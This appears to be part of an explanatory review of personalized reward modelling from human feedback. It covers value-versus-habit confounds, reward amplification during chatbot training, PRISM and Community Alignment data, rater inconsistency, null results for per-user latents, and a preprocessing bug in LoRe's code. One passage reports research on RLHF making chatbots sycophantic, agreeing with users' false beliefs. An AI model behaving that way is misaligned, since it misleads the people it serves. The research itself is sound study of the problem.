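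If we make only the weaker assumption that w is the same in both conditions and that any remaining habit still favours long answers, then w can be at most 0.2. This rules out Vera's w of 1, but does not show whether the user is indifferent to length or dislikes it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a related model in which the reward behind a person's choice depends on their state at the time, including their attention and mood. If these effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out over many labels. But if most annotators work under the same strain, the learned reward will reflect that strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no evidence that such shifts occur in preference data. They note that available datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks and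 earlier tasks, so testing the hypothesis would mostly require new data.

In their formula, the reward itself varies with the person's state, and nothing in it identifies which state shows what the person really wants. A developer who trusts feedback from rested annotators more than feedback from tired ones is making a normative assumption, though an easy one to defend.

### Explanations and reflection

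The system could also ask Felix why he picked the longer answer. If he says "I just clicked on the bigger one", most people would accept this as good evidence of a habit. But he may sincerely say it was more thorough. Since he skimmed it, this might be a guess about his own behaviour.

An explanation is most useful when it leads to a prediction the system can check. If Felix says he chose an answer because it covered more, the system can offer him a shorter one with the same points, as in Hugo's case. If he still picks the longer one, his explanation was incomplete. This doesn't prove he has a habit, since he might value length for a reason he didn't mention.

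Asking users to reflect on which of their own choices they stand by goes further. Hugo might look at a list of his recent clicks and decide he would have preferred the short answers. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that reflection can settle the matter in general. They cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values vary with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued for one of the answers, so what someone endorses on reflection may depend on the arguments they heard most recently.

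A reflective answer is still useful evidence, although these are good reasons not to treat it as the final truth. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that a considered answer counts for more than a hurried click when the two conflict. A developer who adopts this assumption can learn a good deal from Hugo's second thoughts, and can tell users that the system works this way.

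### When merging does no harm

Some uses of a reward model don't require separating w from h. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Merging w and h passes this test when the model is used to predict Felix's next click on the same screen, because the click depends only on w + h.

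Merging is also harmless when the responses don't differ in the affected feature. If the system chooses between two answers of equal length, an error in the length weight cancels out, and what the model has learned about tone or accuracy still applies. Vera's merged weight happens to be correct anyway.

A change of interface can make the model's predictions wrong. Suppose Hugo switches to a voice assistant that reads each answer aloud, so he can no longer skim, and his length habit disappears. He now picks the answer that is 200 words longer 38 per cent of the time, while the model still predicts 73 per cent. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons of behaviour, which do not constrain the reward for any step that was impossible when people gave the feedback. If the step later becomes possible, its learned reward may be anything. Hugo's switch to voice is only analogous,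 because the same answers were available all along and only his way of judging them changed.

### Training a chatbot on a merged reward

Training a chatbot can do more damage because it turns a mild error in the reward into a strong tendency in the answers. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained chatbot's odds of giving one answer over another are the original odds multiplied by e^(difference in reward / penalty weight). Ferrara and colleagues use this to show that, in reward-bias degeneracy, moving an amount c from the annotators' bias into the reward leaves every vote probability unchanged but multiplies the chatbot's odds of showing the attribute by e^(c / penalty weight).

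Suppose the original model is equally likely to give Hugo a 200-word answer or a 400-word one. His merged length weight is 1, so with a penalty weight of 1 the trained chatbot gives the long answer 73 per cent of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.2, it does so 99 per cent of the time. If training had used his actual value of −0.5 instead, that same penalty weight of 0.2 would have reduced the long answer to 8 per cent. Lowering the penalty weight therefore moves the chatbot further from what Hugo wants, and he will keep clicking in favour of the long answers it gives.

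The merged reward can hurt Felix even though he doesn't mind length, because length can compete with something he does care about. Suppose one answer is 200 words longer than another and scores 0.8 lower for accuracy on his own scale. The merged reward is still 0.2 higher for the longer answer, so a chatbot trained hard enough on it will give Felix the less accurate answer almost every time.

Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with signed responses shows this amplification. The simulated annotators had an average bias of about 1 in log-odds, enough for a typical annotator to pick the favoured signature 73 per cent of the time between otherwise equal responses. Ordinary DPO raised the signature's use to 96 per cent. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers knew that the signatures carried no reward.

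That chatbot could absorb only the bias the annotators shared, because it had no information about who was asking. A personalized chatbot receives a latent for each user, so it can also reproduce each user's own habit. Ferrara and colleagues didn't test this case, but it follows from the same formula.

Other work also finds that training can magnify faults in the feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Gao and colleagues' finding that optimizing a chatbot against an imperfect reward model can lower its true performance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, using pairs of responses in which one endorses the user's stated view and the other corrects it. In an idealized setting with unlimited data, if people's choices on these pairs favour agreement, training moves the chatbot towards agreement.

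The paper also describes a cause of this tilt that is not clearly a habit or a value. A user with a false belief may pick the response that agrees with it because they value accuracy and think this response is accurate. A model trained only on the choice can learn that they like being agreed with. According to the paper, the problem is likely to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, and using separate judges could reduce it. This remedy is hard to apply to a personalized reward model, which learns from users' judgements of answers to their own prompts.

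## What do latents fitted to real people's feedback contain?

Hugo and Felix are invented, as are most of the users in the experiments described so far. A latent fitted to real people's feedback could contain their values, their habits, both, or very little about them. Most of the evidence comes from two public datasets that record which answers came from the same person.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

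Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to the participant and two about something controversial. The participant wrote the opening message, saw up to four replies from different models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving the participant two replies to rate at each turn.

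Researchers turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing the replies within a turn. Four ratings give six pairs and two ratings give one, so six conversations of average length yield about 50 pairs. These pairs contain less information than 50 separate choices, because someone who misjudges one of the four replies can get three pairs wrong.

Community Alignment, a larger dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Many annotators judged a large number of conversations, and 44 per cent of the annotations include a written explanation. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so the dataset also shows how different people judge the same responses.

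The main innovation of Community Alignment is how its responses were generated. A dataset can reveal a preference only if the responses differ in the relevant way, and chatbots tend to give similar responses. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. When they asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. They also had little success training models towards particular values using PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. If latents fitted to PRISM contain little about values, this may be partly because the responses are so similar.

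The same paper includes a separate survey of 15,000 people, who chose one of four responses to each of 20 prompts. In every country, people's average choices varied widely along two dimensions of values, including secular versus traditional. But only about 14 of the 20 prompts concerned these dimensions, so some of the variation would have appeared even if everyone had chosen at random. The survey alone can't show how much of the variation would persist if the same people answered again.

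Neither paper lists randomized response order or planned repeats among its dataset's features. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so there was no fixed set of questions to ask them twice. However, some happened to type the same message again and receive the same reply.

### How often do people agree with themselves?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Participants could rate either answer slightly or much better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

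They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68 per cent. Agreement was 74 per cent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". The mismatches included switches to "about the same" as well as reversals.

With only 75 answers, the margin of error on the 68 per cent is about 11 points even if we treat the answers as independent. The gap between "slightly" and "much" is in the direction the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, but it could be due to chance. The strength a person reports also depends on how they use the scale. The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" answers, which gives more influence to people who habitually choose the ends of a scale.

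People's inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict their choices. If people chose between two options, with no ties, and picked their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, their choices would match on retest 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Even a model that knew everyone's favourites would then predict only 80 per cent of their choices. The limit for these pairs is probably somewhat higher, because people could also call two answers the same. But the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, so people may be less consistent on ordinary ones.

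Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for accidental repeats and found 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair rated by a single person. In 20 per cent of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Their paper also reports that the typical participant's scores differed this much in 56 per cent of pairs. Both figures can be right only if a few unusually consistent participants supplied many of the pairs, or if the second figure leaves out people with no inconsistencies.

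The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They selected these cases for inconsistency, so the sample can't show how often people's scores change, but it does suggest why they change. The researchers classified 25 cases as "non-attitudes", answers from someone with no real opinion. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases looked like preferences that people had constructed on the spot, as with the reply about Kanye. Four looked like mistakes or confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real preference that had not yet settled.

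The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers to some of them were only weakly correlated. Plausibly, nobody has a settled opinion about a chatbot's greeting. But the classification relies on the researchers' reading of the content, and a change in how the participant used the slider could explain some cases equally well. If someone rates every reply 40 points higher on a good day, their scores will look erratic even though their comparisons between replies stay the same.

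Wording can also change people's answers. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that meant the same thing but used different words. The same person's scores were within 15 points 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One annotator rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

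Inconsistent answers make a latent harder to estimate, but the person may still have real preferences. Someone who picks the response they prefer 80 per cent of the time would reveal a clear taste over 200 comparisons, if that taste applies across many different questions.

### Removing the personal part of a reward

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tests whether such tastes exist in the two datasets. The researchers set every user's personal deviation from the shared direction to zero and measured how much accuracy changed. They fitted RBD to 200 English-language users of Community Alignment, who made a median of 225 comparisons, and reserved a fifth of the conversation turns for testing. The embeddings came from a pretrained reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they kept fixed.

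The pretrained model predicted 64 per cent of the test choices and RBD predicted 67 per cent. Removing the personal deviations changed RBD's accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The entire improvement came from the part of the reward that all users share.

The deviations did not help at any of the nine penalty strengths the researchers tried, including no penalty, so the penalty on large deviations probably wasn't suppressing real differences between users. The deviations also did not help for the users with the most data, including 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each.

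For simulated users with different tastes, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about 40 percentage points more accurately than a direction fitted to another user chosen at random. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

Adapting the model to new users didn't help either. The researchers fitted RBD to 140 users, froze the shared direction, and then learned only a personal deviation for each of 60 new users. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6 per cent of the new users' choices. With a deviation learned from five comparisons, accuracy fell to 65.4 per cent, because the deviation mostly fitted noise. With 50 comparisons it was 66.1 per cent, still no better than using the shared direction alone.

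In these fits, the per-user latents contained almost nothing about either habits or values that helped predict an individual's choices. If many users had strong and opposite habits that the model could represent, their deviations would have improved its predictions.

### How much could RBD have missed?

To check that RBD could find personal preferences in PRISM, the researchers took the real embeddings and replaced any existing preference along one direction with an artificial one. Half of the simulated users liked that direction and half disliked it, with 15 comparisons each. Accuracy rose from 54 per cent without the artificial preference to 83 per cent with it. So 15 comparisons per user can be enough for RBD to detect a preference.

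But the planted preference was very strong. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so along a random direction two responses typically differ by only about 1/64 of the total distance between them. Even the weaker of the two planted signals in the paper's results was half the typical total distance, or about 32 times that difference. The test shows that RBD can detect an overwhelming preference, but not how weak a preference it could detect. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings encode differently.

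Average accuracy can also hide gains limited to a few users. If personalization raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for one user in 50 and left it unchanged for everyone else, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, about the size of the reported uncertainty.

Another limitation is that the researchers used embeddings from only one reward model, and RBD's rewards are linear in those embeddings. Suppose a user wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions. A linear reward can represent this only if the embeddings already encode the combination of answer length and question type.

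The null result on PRISM could also be due to the small number of comparisons per user and the similarity of the responses. Community Alignment has about ten times as much data per user and deliberately varied responses, so its null result is harder to dismiss. That result is good evidence against large, stable, simple differences in taste among its users, but weaker evidence against subtle ones.

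The shared direction carried useful information, but its content is difficult to name. Directions fitted separately to two halves of a group of 941 users had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, yet they predicted almost the same choices. The concepts that align with the direction may therefore change from one fit to another, even if the model behaves the same way.

The shared direction may also be specific to its dataset. On Community Alignment, the direction from PRISM correctly predicted 60 per cent of choices, fewer than the pretrained model it was supposed to improve on. The direction may reflect what PRISM participants value, the habits they share, or peculiarities of the responses they saw.

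### A formatting error in LoRe's code

The RBD paper also reports a serious error in the code released with LoRe, one of the low-rank methods. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected responses appeared in the chat template with brackets, quotation marks and extra commas.

A model could identify the chosen response from its punctuation without learning anything about preferences. Held-out data didn't reveal the problem because the test pairs were formatted like the training pairs. When the RBD researchers formatted both responses identically, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained reward model. RBD reports that the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the preprocessing explained the difference from the published results.

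Comparing a model's accuracy with the retest figures can expose errors of this kind. If people prefer the same answer only about two-thirds of the time when asked again, a model that predicts 98 per cent of their choices is probably relying on something other than their preferences.

The RBD researchers also fixed a second problem in LoRe's code. The code was meant to keep LoRe's shared scores close to the pretrained model's reward direction, but it had extracted part of an internal layer instead of that direction. Neither correction changes LoRe's formula. On Community Alignment, the corrected version still did about 3 points worse than the pretrained model. It predicted 99.5 per cent of its training choices but only 61 per cent of the test choices, so it had largely memorized the training data.

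### Studies that report gains from personalization

Several other studies report that information about individual users improves predictions. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, the largest gains come from giving a language model extra text about a user. The method, SynthesizeMe, prompts a language model to guess why a user made certain choices, keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices, and uses them to write a short description of the user, or persona. It also selects a few of the user's past comparisons as examples.

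The researchers built a deliberately difficult benchmark from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept users with at least five comparisons, prompts that seemed suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. They split the data by user, so the test users were new to the model. The median user had 22 comparisons in PRISM and 7 in Chatbot Arena.

Adding a user's past comparisons raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter language model judge from 54.4 to 57.8 per cent on PRISM and from 56.7 to 62.0 per cent on Chatbot Arena. But examples of one person's choices also teach the judge what people in general choose. Testing the judge with a different user's examples would help to separate this effect from what it learns about the individual. A reward model of the same size, trained on everyone's comparisons with no information about the individual, did better on both datasets,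 at 63.5 and 71.5 per cent.

Adding personas to such trained reward models made little difference. On PRISM, accuracy fell from 64.3 to 63.1 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model and rose from 63.5 to 64.0 per cent with the largest one. Both changes are well within the uncertainty. The researchers recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges without this training.

VPL did worse than the shared reward model. With the two smaller base models, it predicted 58 per cent of choices on PRISM, compared with 62 and 64 per cent for the shared model. Some of the shared model's advantage may come from having more data, because it was trained on the full datasets, including many comparisons that the benchmark's filters removed.

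*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* provides the strongest evidence for a gain over a shared reward. On PRISM, its method, VRF, correctly predicted 61.8 per cent of choices, compared with 60.1 per cent for the shared reward. The result was similar for users in the training data and for new users. Accuracies varied by about half a point or less across five runs, so the 1.7-point difference is unlikely to be due to random variation in training.

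It is less clear that the gain comes from learning about the individual user. VRF differs from the shared reward in its structure and training objective as well as in its use of each user's comparisons. Replacing its special treatment of uncertainty with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy to 58.2 per cent, below that of the shared reward. VRF's lead over PAL, the closest competing method, was also largest when each new user had given only one comparison. Little can be learned about a person from one comparison, so this lead probably comes mostly from what VRF had learned about users in general.

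VRF has one advantage over RBD: it trains the underlying language model instead of using fixed embeddings, so it might detect personal tastes that a linear reward would miss. Giving VRF another user's comparisons would test this directly, much as RBD was tested with another user's fitted directions. If accuracy then fell to the level of the shared reward, the gain would have come from the individual's own comparisons.

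In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took a simpler approach. They divided 21 people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of choices, compared with 52.1 per cent for a shared model. All three did only slightly better than chance. The researchers call the work preliminary and give no error bars.

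| Study and data | Test choices | Shared reward | With information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBD, Community Alignment | New turns, known users | 67% | 67% |
| RBD, Community Alignment | New users, 50 comparisons each | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| SynthesizeMe, PRISM, 8-billion-parameter model | New users, contested pairs | 64.3% | 63.1% with personas; 58.2% with VPL |
| VRF, PRISM | Known and new users | 60.1% | 61.8% with VRF; 59.2% with VPL |
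| Shashidhar and colleagues, Reddit summaries | New comparisons, known users | 52.1% | 53.2% and 52.7% for the two groups |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the studies used different base models and kept different pairs. Within each row, information about the user adds less than 2 points at best. The VRF paper also supports the correction to LoRe, since its own run of LoRe on PRISM reached 60.0 per cent, almost the same as the shared reward.

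These gains are much smaller than VPL's 25-point lead with simulated users, who were designed to disagree about every pair. Real people agree about many pairs and contradict themselves about others, which leaves much less consistent disagreement between users for a latent to explain.

### What do people disagree about?

Even a small gain could come from habits like Hugo's. The reasons people disagree offer some indication of what a latent might learn.

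Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs. Annotators clearly disagreed about 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories, and a disagreement could have more than one cause. These were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
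|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. Their categories make this plausible, but they assigned disagreements to them by reading the responses and judgements, without asking the annotators for their reasons. Vera's disagreements with Nora about a long answer would go into the same category as Hugo's. The two most common causes of disagreement were length and formatting, and both habits and values can easily shape people's preferences about these.

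The study compares answers from different people, not repeated answers from the same person, so it also can't show how much of the disagreement is stable. We can't use the 68 per cent retest rate to estimate this, because it comes from a different group of people answering different questions on a different scale.

### Have researchers looked for habits in the latents?

None of the studies of PRISM and Community Alignment tests whether a real user's fitted latent reflects a habit of choosing responses that are longer, more heavily formatted or shown first. The RBD researchers interpreted individual directions only for simulated users, whose preferences they knew. For real users, they examined the shared direction, which aligned slightly with a concept they called "formatting" (cosine 0.05). This suggests that users share a slight attraction to formatting, which could be a habit or a value.

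In Community Alignment, choosing whichever response had more words would predict only 50.8 per cent of people's choices, and the paper concludes that length doesn't predict preference. That is true on average, but some users could strongly prefer longer responses while others strongly prefer shorter ones, and these preferences would cancel out. Counting how often each user picks the longer response would be a simple way to check this, although it wouldn't show why they picked it.

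PRISM is even less suited to studying length. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep their replies to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. This was sensible, but it leaves little room for a habit like Hugo's to appear. A latent fitted to PRISM might contain no length habit even if half the participants would show one with an ordinary chatbot.

The SynthesizeMe researchers came closest to checking the personas they had inferred for users against something other than clicks. PRISM participants had written a short statement before their conversations about how they wanted an AI to behave. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona and statement seemed to describe the same person. With personas from the largest model, it classified 56 per cent of the true pairs as matches, compared with 46 to 47 per cent of random pairs.

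The difference of about 10 points suggests that the personas contain something the users would recognize as their own. But the model that wrote each persona could also read the user's prompts. Someone who asks about religion may get a persona that mentions faith, and this could match their statement regardless of which replies they preferred. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities participants called important in the survey and the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. So a mismatch between a persona and a statement wouldn't prove that the persona had captured a habit.

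RBD, LoRe and VRF, like VPL, score responses from embeddings that don't record screen position, so their latents can't represent a user's tendency to choose the first option. Failing to find that tendency in a latent would not show that the user doesn't have it.

Some rating habits affect a latent before training begins. Converting PRISM's ratings into comparisons removes leniency, but how widely a participant spreads their scores still matters, because SynthesizeMe discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 10 points. Suppose two participants prefer the same reply equally strongly. One uses the whole slider and rates the replies 80 and 40, while the other stays near the middle and rates them 54 and 47. Only the first participant's preference goes into the training data.
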